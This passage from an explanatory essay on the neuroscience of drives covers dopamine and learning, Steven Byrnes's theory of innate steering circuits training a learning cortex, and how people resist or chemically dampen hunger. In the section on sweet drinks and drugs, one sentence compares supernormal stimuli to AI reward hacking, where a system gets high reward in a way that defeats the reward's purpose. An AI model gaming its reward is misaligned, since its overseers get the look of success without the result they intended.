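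Three years earlier, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge had found that a rat's behaviour can change much faster. They showed rats a lever just before squirting a solution about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths, and the rats soon learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies react as if they lacked sodium, and brought the lever back without any salt. The rats immediately approached, sniffed and nibbled the lever, although nothing pleasant had ever followed it. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, animals can make this switch even if they have never been short of salt.

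The error formula can't explain this by itself, because the lever had acquired a negative value and the formula changes a value only when the animal has another experience. One solution, proposed in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, is that the brain adjusts the stored value to suit the body's current state whenever the cue appears. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* connects this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that hunger makes the signs of food more attractive, much as it makes food taste better.

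Whether dopamine causes the sudden switch is less clear. Cone's rats needed training before a salt cue raised their dopamine, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever at the first opportunity. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) confirmed that a lack of sodium changes how dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt. Yet when they blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the rats wanted salt as much as before. Some other signal must be able to make salt attractive.

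The salt experiments matter to Musk's argument because they show that bodily needs can direct behavior as well as train it. A rat that avoided the lever in the morning could seek it out in the afternoon without having learned anything new about it. This resembles a command, since a change in the rat's body redirected its behavior. But the rat also relied on what it already knew, approaching the lever only because it had learned to associate it with salt.

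### How far the training reaches into the cortex

Dopamine fibres are dense throughout the striatum but much less evenly spread in the cortex. In rats they are concentrated towards the front of the cortex. In primates they cover more of it, with many in the motor and prefrontal areas and few in the primary visual cortex. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) accordingly describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the striatum and the frontal cortex.

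This lets dopamine train the brain's choices without changing much of the cortex. The cortex could learn on its own where the noodle bar is and what is on the menu, while dopamine altered the connections in the striatum that determine whether she goes there. The cortex would then be more like an adviser, and the striatum would learn when to follow its advice.

Some experiments show that dopamine can also change the cortex. In 2001 Shaowen Bao, Vincent Chan and Michael Merzenich repeatedly played a tone to rats while electrically stimulating the ventral tegmental area. Afterwards, more of the primary auditory cortex responded to that tone, and less to tones of nearby pitch, even though the rats did not have to do anything.

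Katiuska Molina-Luna and colleagues (2009) destroyed the dopamine fibres in the motor cortex of rats. The rats then had trouble learning to reach for food with a paw, and a drug that replaced the missing dopamine restored their ability to learn. Rats that had learned the skill before losing these fibres could still perform it. Dopamine in the motor cortex is therefore important for learning a skill, at least in rats. But the experiment doesn't show that dopamine acts there as an error signal. It might make connections easier to change, while something else determines how they change.

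Much learning also seems to need no reward. In 1996, Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-old babies two minutes of nonsense speech without pauses. The babies could then distinguish groups of syllables that had always occurred together from groups that had just happened to be adjacent, though they received no reward for doing so. Many neuroscientists think that much of the cortex learns in this way, by predicting the next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. On this view, the prediction error measures how far the input differs from the prediction, whether or not the input is welcome.

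An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests a position between these. Its author has argued since 2016 that evolution probably gave different parts of the cortex different learning goals, suited to what the animal needs to know. If so, the body's needs could influence what the cortex learns without a reward for each lesson. The proposal is plausible, but most of its details are still unknown.

Reward can also influence learning after training ends. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained an artificial neural network on many versions of a simple gambling problem. In each version, it chose repeatedly between two options whose odds it did not know. During training, reward prediction errors changed the network's connections. The researchers then froze the connections and gave the network new versions of the problem. It still learned to favour the better option, because it received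 its previous choice and the result as inputs, and its activity kept a record of how the options had performed.

Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in this way, slowly shaping a network that can then learn quickly by itself. The idea fits a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After hundreds of such problems, the monkeys needed only one try to know which object to choose. The simulation shows that a simple reward signal can train a system to solve problems that the signal never covered, though it doesn't prove that the monkeys' brains worked like the network. If the brain works this way, the drives would not need to guide each new piece of learning, but they would also have less opportunity to correct what the cortex learned.

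### What else dopamine might signal

The reward prediction error is still the leading account of short bursts of dopamine, but several groups have challenged it. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that when something important happens, such as a sip of sugar water, an animal learns by looking back to work out what tends to come before it. Dopamine would then indicate that an event is worth explaining. The researchers compared the two theories in eight tests and found that theirs fitted the results every time. In one test, mice received sugar water at random moments, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience. Under the prediction error theory, the response should have shrunk as the mice came to expect more sugar water.

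A more recent study in mice, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, supports a theory of the same kind. It found that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. Mice that get rewards a tenth as often learn ten times as much from each one, so they learn equally well over the same period. With a fixed learning rate, α, the standard formula wrongly predicts that mice with more rewards will be ahead. Letting α increase with the interval could correct this prediction, but the increase would still need an explanation.

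Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, doubt that dopamine teaches animals how much a cue is worth. An animal could instead learn directly what to do, without first learning to predict the reward. The researchers recorded the face and body movements of mice learning that a cue came before a reward. The mice's dopamine responses to their first rewards predicted the behaviour they later developed, but not how strongly their dopamine neurons would come to respond to the cue. The researchers conclude that dopamine adjusts how quickly animals learn from their actions.

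All these theories still connect reward to learning, so they would change the details of service by training more than the general idea. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) presents a greater difficulty because it reports a dopamine signal unrelated to reward. Mice heard a burst of overlapping tones and had to go left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, it rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and the size of the reward made no significant difference.

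This second signal seemed to reflect how unexpected the *movement* was. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal again. When they stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse responded to a sound, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice when it next heard that sound. The researchers conclude that this signal strengthens whatever an animal repeatedly does in a given situation. The signal alone couldn't teach the mice to find rewards, but it could turn a previously rewarded choice into a stable habit.

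Such a habit can outlast the need behind it. The woman at the desk may first choose a lunch counter because the food is good, then keep going there after the cook has left and the food has got worse. Repetition would then be sustaining a habit that her drives started. The bad lunches would still produce negative errors, which would probably break the habit eventually, but until then it would not serve her drives very well.

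### Actions, plans and beliefs

The evidence is strongest for the claim that dopamine affects which actions an animal repeats. It probably affects plans in the same way. The striatum receives signals from the prefrontal cortex as well as from the motor areas, so dopamine could make it easier to return to a line of thought that has led to good results, just as it makes it easier to repeat a movement. This is still partly an inference, because a rat's plans are much harder to record than its lever presses.

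Some experiments suggest that dopamine affects beliefs. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward for either. Dopamine in two parts of the striatum rose and fell with errors in predicting these cues too. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which cues. The rats learned the connections, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Steinberg's rats may likewise have gone to the port because the visual cue made them expect sugar water, rather than because they had come to like the cue.

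Dopamine may help an animal learn what follows what, but the animal's needs still don't decide what it learns. In Costa's experiment, the researchers arranged for the second cue to follow the first, and a rat that learned the opposite would have been wrong. Hunger may lead a person to notice bakeries and remember where they are, and people do sometimes believe what suits them. But someone who has found a bakery locked on a few Mondays will stop expecting bread there on Mondays, however hungry they are.

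This independence helps make the cortex useful to the drives, because a brain that expected food wherever it was hungry would be bad at finding any. But knowledge that doesn't depend on hunger can also be used to resist hunger. The woman who has learned where to find the best noodles in the neighbourhood can use it to plan a walk that avoids them.

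## Innate steering and a learning cortex: the strongest version of the claim

Rewards for food and salt help explain how a woman comes to favour one lunch counter, but not why she lies awake over a debt or wants a colleague's respect. Debts and colleagues depend on the society she lives in, so she can't have been born with a circuit for either. But an account of how the cortex serves the drives has to cover such worries, because they take up a good part of an adult's day.

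Steven Byrnes offers a version of this claim in a series of online essays that he began in 2022. Like Musk, he thinks a simple part of the brain directs a clever one, but he places the boundary between them differently and explains how the simple part might direct the clever one.

### Parts that learn and parts that steer

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through experience. An artificial neural network with random starting connections learns from scratch, and so does any memory that starts out empty. He assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume to what he calls the learning subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem.

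Genes still specify the learning subsystem's general wiring and its rules for learning, but they specify much more in the steering subsystem, including particular responses to particular situations. Some steering circuits act on the body directly, for instance by raising goosebumps in the cold. Others send signals that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a person's work in roughly the same way, and that these signals are the main reason one learns to bury nuts and the other to seek status. Programmers can likewise get one learning algorithm to master chess or Go by changing what they reward.

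This is service by training, and it doesn't depend on the triune brain theory. Byrnes calls MacLean's theory "rubbish", and names Musk among the people who tell a similar two-part story but still describe one part as old and the other as new. In his own version neither part is newer, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had a simple learning part and a simple steering part. He thinks the arrangement may be older still. In fruit flies, signals about smells go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to another area that handles innate responses.

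Both parts have grown since then, but not equally. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in people, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 77 per cent in some parrots, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. Byrnes infers that flexible intelligence requires a very large learning subsystem. This agrees with Musk's premise that the part that serves is much more capable than the part it serves.

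Musk's "limbic system" fits the split between learning and steering less well. Two of its best-known parts, the amygdala and the hippocampus, belong on the learning side with the cortex. When LeDoux's rats came to freeze at a tone, the amygdala learned that the tone predicted a shock, while innate circuits elsewhere registered the shock and produced the freezing. Much of the classical limbic system is therefore trained too. The steering comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are doubtful members of the limbic system at best.

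### How an innate circuit could reward a thought

A dark shape that grows quickly in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird. A mouse that had to learn this from experience might be killed the first time. The mouse brainstem apparently has an innate detector for such shapes that connects directly to circuits for running away.

Genes could not have put that detector in the visual cortex. Some neurons there may well come to respond to diving birds, but which ones do depends on what the mouse has seen, so genes can't specify a connection to them. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. It uses the superior colliculus, an area in the midbrain, for vision and a cell group in the lower brainstem for taste.

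These senses can detect a snake or a sweet taste, but not a debt. In his Asterisk essay, Adam Marblestone writes that he would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admired, and he thinks the shame would come largely from his steering subsystem. Yet nothing in that subsystem represents scientists or admiration. His cortex does represent them, but in neurons that his genes could not have picked out in advance.

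Byrnes's solution is a set of learned circuits he calls thought assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and uses them to predict one thing the steering circuits are about to do, such as release a stress hormone, raise goosebumps or make the person cry. He suggests there are hundreds or even thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and related areas. The steering circuits never have to interpret the thought itself, because they receive only predictions about innate responses they already produce.

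Marblestone considers laughter one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, and play lets young animals practise fighting and fleeing without getting hurt. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are signs of mild danger but not of serious trouble. On this account, when a father tickles his baby, his fingers at her ribs are a sign of mild danger and nothing else is wrong, so she laughs without having learned to.

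While this happens, her cortex also represents her father's face and his wiggling fingers. An assessor for laughter receives both signals, but at first it has no useful connections. Each time it predicts wrongly, the connections from whichever neurons were active change so as to reduce the error. A simple rule of this kind is

w ← w + α(y − p)

Here *w* is the strength of an active connection, *y* is 1 if she laughs and 0 if she doesn't, and *p* is the prediction, which is the sum of the strengths of all the active connections. The learning rate, *α*, is 0.5 in this example. Suppose her father sometimes tickles her and sometimes only looks into the cot.

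| What she sees | Does she laugh? | Prediction | Strength for fingers afterwards | Strength for face afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers and face | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Face only | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fingers and face | Yes | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Face only | No | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |

If this continues, the strength for fingers approaches 1 and the strength for the face approaches 0. The assessor comes to depend on the sign that matters, although the baby's genes did not specify which sign that was. Dopamine neurons are thought to support learning from a similar error, but the target there is reward, whereas here it is one particular innate response.

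Soon she laughs when her father wiggles his fingers from across the room, because the prediction itself can help set off the response. In peekaboo, the mild danger is a face that disappears. As she grows up, her cortex learns more abstract patterns, such as insults, awkward silences and people who are only pretending to be cross, and the assessor can draw on those too. At thirty, she laughs when her manager announces at the start of a meeting that everyone is fired and then grins. Her hypothalamus has no representation of jobs, but it receives a prediction built from many earlier occasions when something alarming proved harmless.

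Shame before an admired scientist would develop by the same route. Innate circuits could detect tickling, which is a physical event, but nobody has established what the equivalent is for shame, so the explanation has a gap at its first step.

### Predictions that reach further ahead

Laughter follows tickling within moments, but the consequences of a debt may take months to arrive. Byrnes addresses such delays in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*. When the steering circuits have no better information, they act on an assessor's prediction and send it back as if it were the actual outcome. The assessor can then learn to predict that prediction from whatever came just before it. Repeating this step lets it predict events further ahead, such as a meal ten minutes away. Byrnes notes that this is closely related to how the dopamine formula moves an error from the juice to the light.

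At other times the steering circuits have information of their own and can overrule the prediction. This could explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats suddenly approached the lever they had learned to associate with salt. An assessor of how good or bad things were would still have rated the lever poorly. But another assessor would have predicted the taste of salt, and steering circuits that monitor sodium could have used that prediction to reverse the rating.

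Byrnes also thinks that a thought with a good overall rating persists and can lead to action, while one with a bad rating gives way to another. Suppose the woman with the debt considers ignoring the latest letter from her bank. She pictures her sister finding out, feels a pang, and begins to work out what she could pay this month. Only her cortex represents the debt, but the pang depends on innate responses that her assessors have learned to anticipate. After enough repetition, being free of debt becomes a goal she pursues without thinking of her sister.

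The steering circuits would then have a form of command over the learning cortex as well as training it, because they could cut off a thought while she was having it. This command is weaker than it sounds, because when the circuits merely send back an assessor's rating, nearly all the information behind that rating comes from the learning side, as Byrnes accepts. He also objects to treating the two subsystems as rival agents, and compares them to interlocking gears in one machine. He describes the steering subsystem as having no understanding of the world and no plans. "Dumb thing" is therefore a fair description of it, but "controls" misleadingly suggests that it has a will of its own.

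### Many copies or many types

If Byrnes is right, the two subsystems should look different under a microscope. A region that can learn almost anything could consist of many copies of the same few components, like a memory chip, whereas one that contains hundreds of separate innate responses would need specialised parts for each.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint by Fei Chen and Evan Macosko that has not been peer reviewed, argues that the mouse brain fits this description. In 2023 several research groups published atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain into thousands of types, based on which genes are active in them. The greatest variety is in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (where Laplane's inert patients had most of their damage). The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum largely repeat the same types, with modest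 local differences. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to be especially varied, and Richard Masland suggested in 2004 that it might contain as many as 1,000 types of cell.

Chen and Macosko express the contrast as a power law:

number of cell types = k × (number of neurons)ᵇ

The constant *k* sets the overall level, and the exponent *b* determines how quickly variety increases with size. They describe the relation as sublinear for the learning subsystem (*b* is less than 1) and superlinear for the steering subsystem (*b* is more than 1). A region with ten times as many neurons as another would have only about 1.3 times as many types of neuron if *b* were 0.1, but about 16 times as many if *b* were 1.2.

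They attribute the variety to the amount of detail an innate behaviour requires. To swallow safely, an animal has to contract dozens of muscles in the right order while taking account of its breathing and what is in its mouth and stomach. Swallowing is one of hundreds of behaviours that the steering subsystem has to store and run. Adding to the cortex is simpler, because evolution can make more of what is already there. This may be how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only about six million years.

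The atlases are good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great deal of innate machinery. But much of that machinery might only run the body. Swallowing needs specialised neurons whether or not any of them train the cortex. The thalamus is also an awkward case, because it is among the most varied regions and Chen and Macosko don't list it in either subsystem. They don't assign the amygdala by name either, so their preprint gives little direct support to Byrnes's decision to put it on the learning side.

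The preprint isn't an independent confirmation of Byrnes's theory either. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, and they thank him for help during the writing and Marblestone for conversations. This influence matters for the paper's interpretation of its cell counts, but not for the counts themselves.

### Lonely mice and practising finches

Experiments on social behaviour come closer to showing where a drive originates. According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant. These circuits lead a lonely mouse to look for company and to interact more than usual when it finds some. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has found other hypothalamic neurons that combine information about a mouse's drive state and social contact to determine whether it mates.

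Dulac's group describes its circuit as controlling "social homeostasis". If that is right, mice may have something like a set point for company, and Keramati and Gutkin's rule for food and water could apply more widely. But a mouse can seek company without understanding friendship. These experiments locate a drive, but they don't explain how a person's need for company becomes a wish to keep in touch with a particular friend from school.

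Songbirds provide better evidence that a reward signal can depend on something learned. A young male zebra finch listens to an older male, remembers his song, and practises thousands of times until he can copy it closely. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing finches. About half the time a bird sang a certain syllable, they played a sound that made the syllable seem wrong, and the neurons fired less than usual. When the syllable was undistorted, the neurons fired more than usual, much as a monkey's dopamine neurons do after unexpected juice.

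The bird got no food or drink for singing well. He seemed to be comparing his song with an expectation of how it should sound, which he had learned from a tutor. His genes could not have specified that tutor's song, but they evidently gave him a way to treat a match as a success. When a male sings to a female, his dopamine neurons respond much less to errors, so he performs the song he has instead of trying to improve it.

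Marblestone suggests that the finch's brain first builds something like a thought assessor for how well the song matches, then uses it to train the singing. That is possible, but songbirds also have brain areas dedicated to song, and evolution might have given those areas a way to compare sounds that works only for song. Byrnes's theory needs assessors that can handle any thought a person can have.

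He also needs a lot of them, and fruit flies offer some encouragement. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, so even a very small brain can use many separate training signals. But hundreds or thousands of assessors in a person is far more than 20 compartments in a fly, and nobody has shown that the two work in the same way.

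### Where the division is less clean

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes gives four reasons for thinking that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum begin with little useful content. Three are general considerations about how the brain works, evidence from newborns, and the similar structure of different parts of the cortex. The fourth is that some brain circuits may mix incoming signals partly at random. If they do, genes can't determine what a neuron further along will represent, so the neuron has to learn it. He says he isn't sure whether other neuroscientists would consider his view mainstream.

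Some experiments support him. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets that had surgery as newborns to redirect signals from their eyes into the pathway for hearing. The ferrets grew up to respond to lights as lights, even when the signals could reach only the cortex that normally processes sound. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the patches of visual cortex that usually specialise in them.

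But Arcaro and Livingstone also found that newborn monkeys already have orderly maps of the visual field across much of the visual cortex. Hardly anyone believes that the cortex is completely uniform. Different areas have different connections and different proportions of cell types from the start, and nerve activity begins to shape them before birth, so there is no clear moment when construction ends and learning begins.

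This is a serious objection to the phrase "from scratch", but perhaps a minor one to the rest of the theory. Thought assessors would still be useful if the cortex had a detailed innate layout, as long as genes could not determine where it would represent debts and colleagues. Innate drives within the cortex itself would be a bigger problem for the theory. Rolls's recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, where neurons respond to how rewarding a taste is at that moment, do not settle whether such drives exist. The neurons might have learned their values from innate signals about taste and fullness, or the cortex might contribute something to those values that it did not learn from any steering circuit.

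The amygdala doesn't fit neatly on the learning side either. In 2014 Cory Root, Richard Axel and colleagues showed that mice rely on part of it for their innate avoidance of a chemical in fox droppings. Byrnes could reassign that part to the steering subsystem without much damage to his theory, but the boundary between the two subsystems would then run through the amygdala.

Change on the steering side poses a different problem. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that puberty, body fat and social dominance can all alter the strength of innate drives. They compare this to updating a variable in a program whose rules stay the same, and contrast it with how the cortex learns. The comparison works well for a hormone that turns an appetite up or down, but less well for an experiment they cite on aggression in mice, where experience altered an innate behaviour through long-term potentiation. This is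 a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons, which researchers first discovered in the hippocampus and regard as a basis of memory. So at least some steering circuits change with experience by a mechanism that learning circuits also use.

Steering that changes too little also causes problems. Caribou time their spring migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate has warmed, the plants have started growing earlier, but the caribou still migrate by day length, so their innate drive no longer serves them as well as it did.

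The greatest weakness is that nobody has directly tested whether thought assessors exist. Tickling might provide a test. In 2016 Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht found that rats make high-pitched calls when they are tickled and when they playfully chase the hand that tickles them. An assessor for these calls would be a group of neurons that learned to predict them from the sight of the hand. If researchers could find such neurons and silence the innate circuits that trigger the calls, the neurons' response to the hand should gradually fade, because their predictions would keep failing. If the response didn't fade, that would be evidence against Byrnes's theory.

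Ishiyama and Brecht's results also show why the test would be hard to interpret. They produced the same calls by stimulating an area of the cortex that processes touch, so even in rats the innate response is difficult to separate from the cortex's contribution. The difficulties are much greater in people. Marblestone expects a proper test of the theory to require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He describes looking for assessors without better maps as something of a fishing expedition.

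### Compassion and curiosity as drives

Musk's examples of the simpler part's drives are hunger, anger and sex. It would be a mistake to conclude that people's better motives come from the cortex, though some advocates of a two-part brain have done so. The neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, for example, contrasts the intelligent neocortex with a brutish old brain that could ruin its hopes for a better future. Byrnes replies that Hawkins also says the neocortex has no goals or values by itself, which would mean it can't hope for anything.

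Byrnes holds that all motives come ultimately from the steering subsystem, including the wish for justice and the love of a friend. His argument is close to Hume's. If you ask someone why she cares about fairness, and then why she cares about the reason she gives, she will eventually reach something that simply matters to her. A cortex that only learned to predict sights and sounds would never supply that final motive. He compares this to MuZero, a program that mastered Go and chess through reward. If its programmers had set every reward to zero, it would have made random moves forever.

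Chen and Macosko likewise count compassion, social bonding and curiosity as innate drives. They cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus caused patients to feel despair or shame. These cases suggest that deep circuits can help produce a complex social emotion even when nothing social has prompted it. The patients also had a working cortex, so the cases don't show that deep circuits can do this alone.

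Researchers have found groups of neurons in the rodent hypothalamus that promote parenting and others that promote attack. Curiosity may also begin as an innate drive, since an infant has to explore before it can know that exploring is useful. Byrnes suspects that this drive matters most early in life. Adults may seek information largely because doing so has worked before, in which case it is more a habit of the learning subsystem than an innate drive.

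If this is right, the simpler part of the brain is the source of much that people admire in one another, along with their greed and rage. It also means that intelligence doesn't bring compassion with it, a conclusion Byrnes extends to AI. He points to people he has known who understood ethics well enough to answer questions about it and could carry out elaborate plans, but had little of the usual concern for others. On his account, their cortex had learned as much as anyone's, but a different set of drives had trained it.

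## When people resist, trick or change their drives

People starve themselves for a cause, choose sweet drinks that contain no sugar, and pay for injections that make them less hungry. These behaviors are odd if innate drives are the source of everything people care about. They are a good test of service by result, the claim that what people do with the cortex tends to satisfy their drives.

### Refusing food

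In August 2026 about 83 prisoners in Port Sudan stopped eating because the authorities had held them for almost two years without finishing their trials. They shut the door of their cell block and turned away officers who asked them to end the strike. According to Radio Dabanga's *Port Sudan Prisoners Suspend Hunger Strike Until Sunday* (2026), they suspended it after officials agreed to assign three judges and rule on the cases within two months. Villagran (2026), in *In a Texas ICE Camp, a Hunger Strike to Protest Indefinite Detention*, reports a similar strike by immigrants in Texas who want to be moved out of the territory of a federal appeals court that has allowed the government to hold them indefinitely.

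Some hunger strikers die, as Terence MacSwiney, the Lord Mayor of Cork, did in a London prison in October 1920 after 74 days without food. He and other Irish strikers lasted so long that many people thought someone was secretly feeding them. Macfie (1920), in *Death from Starvation*, replied that their survival was not very surprising, since one man had already fasted for 45 days as an experiment. According to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, a person of normal weight who takes only fluids survives for two to three months on average. A striker therefore has weeks to change his mind, although the study warns that long fasting can cause delusions and severely impair decision-making.

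Many people who fast completely say that their hunger fades after a few days, so a hunger strike may take less resistance than it seems. Eating too little for months is a harder test of whether people can resist hunger. In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 conscientious objectors in Minnesota on about half their usual food for 24 weeks. They had volunteered to help relief workers learn how to feed starving people after the war. They lost about a quarter of their weight and became obsessed with food, and some began to collect cookbooks. A few broke the diet, but most kept to it despite their hunger.

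In 2012 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues reported on 205 adults in Germany who answered questions about their desires several times a day in everyday life. They said they gave in 17 per cent of the time when they tried to resist a desire and 70 per cent when they didn't. But a dieter has to keep resisting for years. In 2001 James Anderson and colleagues combined 29 American studies of weight loss and found that, after five years, people had kept off less than a quarter of the weight they first lost. A dieter may well resist on most evenings and still end up close to his old weight.

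### Lifelong celibacy

Catholic priests, and monks and nuns of several religions, promise to give up sex for life. Richard Sipe, a former priest who became a psychotherapist, estimated from years of interviews that only about half of American priests were celibate at any given time. Some of those who keep the promise may have had little sexual desire to begin with. But some people with an ordinary sex drive have almost certainly kept it too, leaving that drive unsatisfied for decades.

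In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues published a study of villages in western China where parents often sent a son to a Buddhist monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had more children than other men, perhaps because they had less competition for the family's property. Celibacy can therefore help spread a family's genes while leaving the monk's own sex drive unsatisfied. Contraception has the opposite effect, since it lets people satisfy the drive without passing on their genes.

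### Is there always another drive?

The obvious reply is that these people are serving one drive at the expense of another. The hunger striker is loyal to the other prisoners or longs to be free, and the priest enjoys the respect of his parish. This is often plausible, since few people starve themselves for a cause unless someone they admire cares about it.

As with the man on a diet, nobody can test this reply without deciding which drives count. A researcher might choose Panksepp's seven emotional systems and the main bodily needs, measure how strongly each drive affects a group of volunteers, and predict who will give up first during a difficult fast. If her predictions were no better than guesses, the drives on her list would not explain the volunteers' persistence.

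Byrnes's theory allows a more direct test, in principle. If loyalty depends on innate social reactions, a person who lost those reactions through an injury should gradually stop making sacrifices for friends as the habit wore off. If he went on making them for years, that would count against the theory. Nobody could ethically cause such an injury, and natural injuries rarely remove only these reactions.

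Even where the reply is right, it supports service by training, which is a claim about where motives come from, much more than service by result. Suppose loyalty did move MacSwiney to refuse food. His death still ended any chance of satisfying his hunger, his loyalty or any other drive, so by result his cortex served none of them well. Such deaths are very rare, but they show that service by result, which holds for most people most of the time, doesn't guarantee what a particular person will do.

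### Sweet drinks, pictures and drugs

In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen described how an oystercatcher, a wading bird, will try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it sets off an innate response more strongly than the natural object does. The response normally keeps the bird's eggs warm, but here it is directed at a model that cannot hatch.

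People make supernormal stimuli for themselves, such as pornography, which produces sexual arousal with no partner present. Pictures also appeal to other primates. In 2005 Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt found that male macaques would give up some fruit juice to look at photographs of females' hindquarters or of high-ranking monkeys' faces. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* lists processed sugar, addictive substances, sedentary entertainment and social media as exploiting people's innate drives to take in calories, save energy and win approval. Chen and Macosko compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

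Sweeteners are harder to classify. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water, because sensors in the gut had signalled to the brain which drink contained sugar. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, Janne de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 children a daily drink for 18 months, and those whose drink contained sweetener instead of sugar gained about a kilogram less. Parents of a child who already eats enough may want to trick the child's drive for sugar with a drink that tastes sweet but supplies no energy.

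Addictive drugs can bypass the senses altogether. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine, so dopamine builds up whether or not anything good has happened. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish worked out what this might do to an animal that learns from reward prediction errors. He changed the usual formula to

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where *D* is the extra dopamine that the drug produces and "max" means the larger of the two quantities. The error for juice shrinks to zero once the animal expects it, but this one can never fall below *D*.

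Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of 1, *D* is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and no further reward follows. The first dose gives an error of 1.5 and raises the expected value to 0.75. The second gives an error of 0.75 and raises it to 1.125. From the third dose on, the error stays at 0.5, so each dose raises the expected value by another 0.25, without limit. The expected value of juice with the same reward would never rise above 1.

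The model explains how someone could come to value a drug above food or family, but at least one of its predictions has failed. If cocaine always produces a positive error, rats should learn about a new cue for cocaine even when an older cue already predicts it. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, and the rats learned little about the new cue, as they would have with food. Addiction also does not always last. Lee Robins studied American soldiers after they returned from Vietnam and found that only about 5 per cent of those who had been addicted to heroin or other narcotics there became addicted again within a year.

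Whether a trick serves a drive depends on what counts as satisfying it. Cocaine serves some drives extremely well for an hour if the feeling is enough, but it fails completely if the drive's biological function has to be fulfilled. The electrical stimulation for which Routtenberg and Lindy's rats gave up food fails in the same way. Musk talks about making the limbic system *happy*, which better fits the view that the feeling is enough, and on that view a drug dealer also serves the limbic system.

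### Turning a drive down

Until recently, people could do little about unwanted hunger except resist it. Now they can reduce it with semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells for weight loss as Wegovy. The drug imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that helps people feel full, and it lasts about a week. If the woman at the desk took it, her brain would receive a signal of a meal she hadn't eaten, and she might well keep working at noon.

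John Wilding and colleagues gave 1,961 adults with obesity or excess weight weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. They reported in 2021 that those on semaglutide lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight, against 2.4 per cent for those on the placebo. A year later Ania Jastreboff and colleagues reported an average loss of about 21 per cent over 72 weeks with the highest dose of tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone. In a smaller study by John Blundell and colleagues, people who could eat as much as they liked took in 24 per cent less energy on semaglutide and reported fewer cravings. By November 2025 about one in eight American adults was taking a drug of this kind for weight loss or for a condition such as diabetes, according to a poll by the health research organisation KFF.

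The drugs reduce hunger only while people take them. Wilding and colleagues followed some of their volunteers for a year after treatment and found that these volunteers had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

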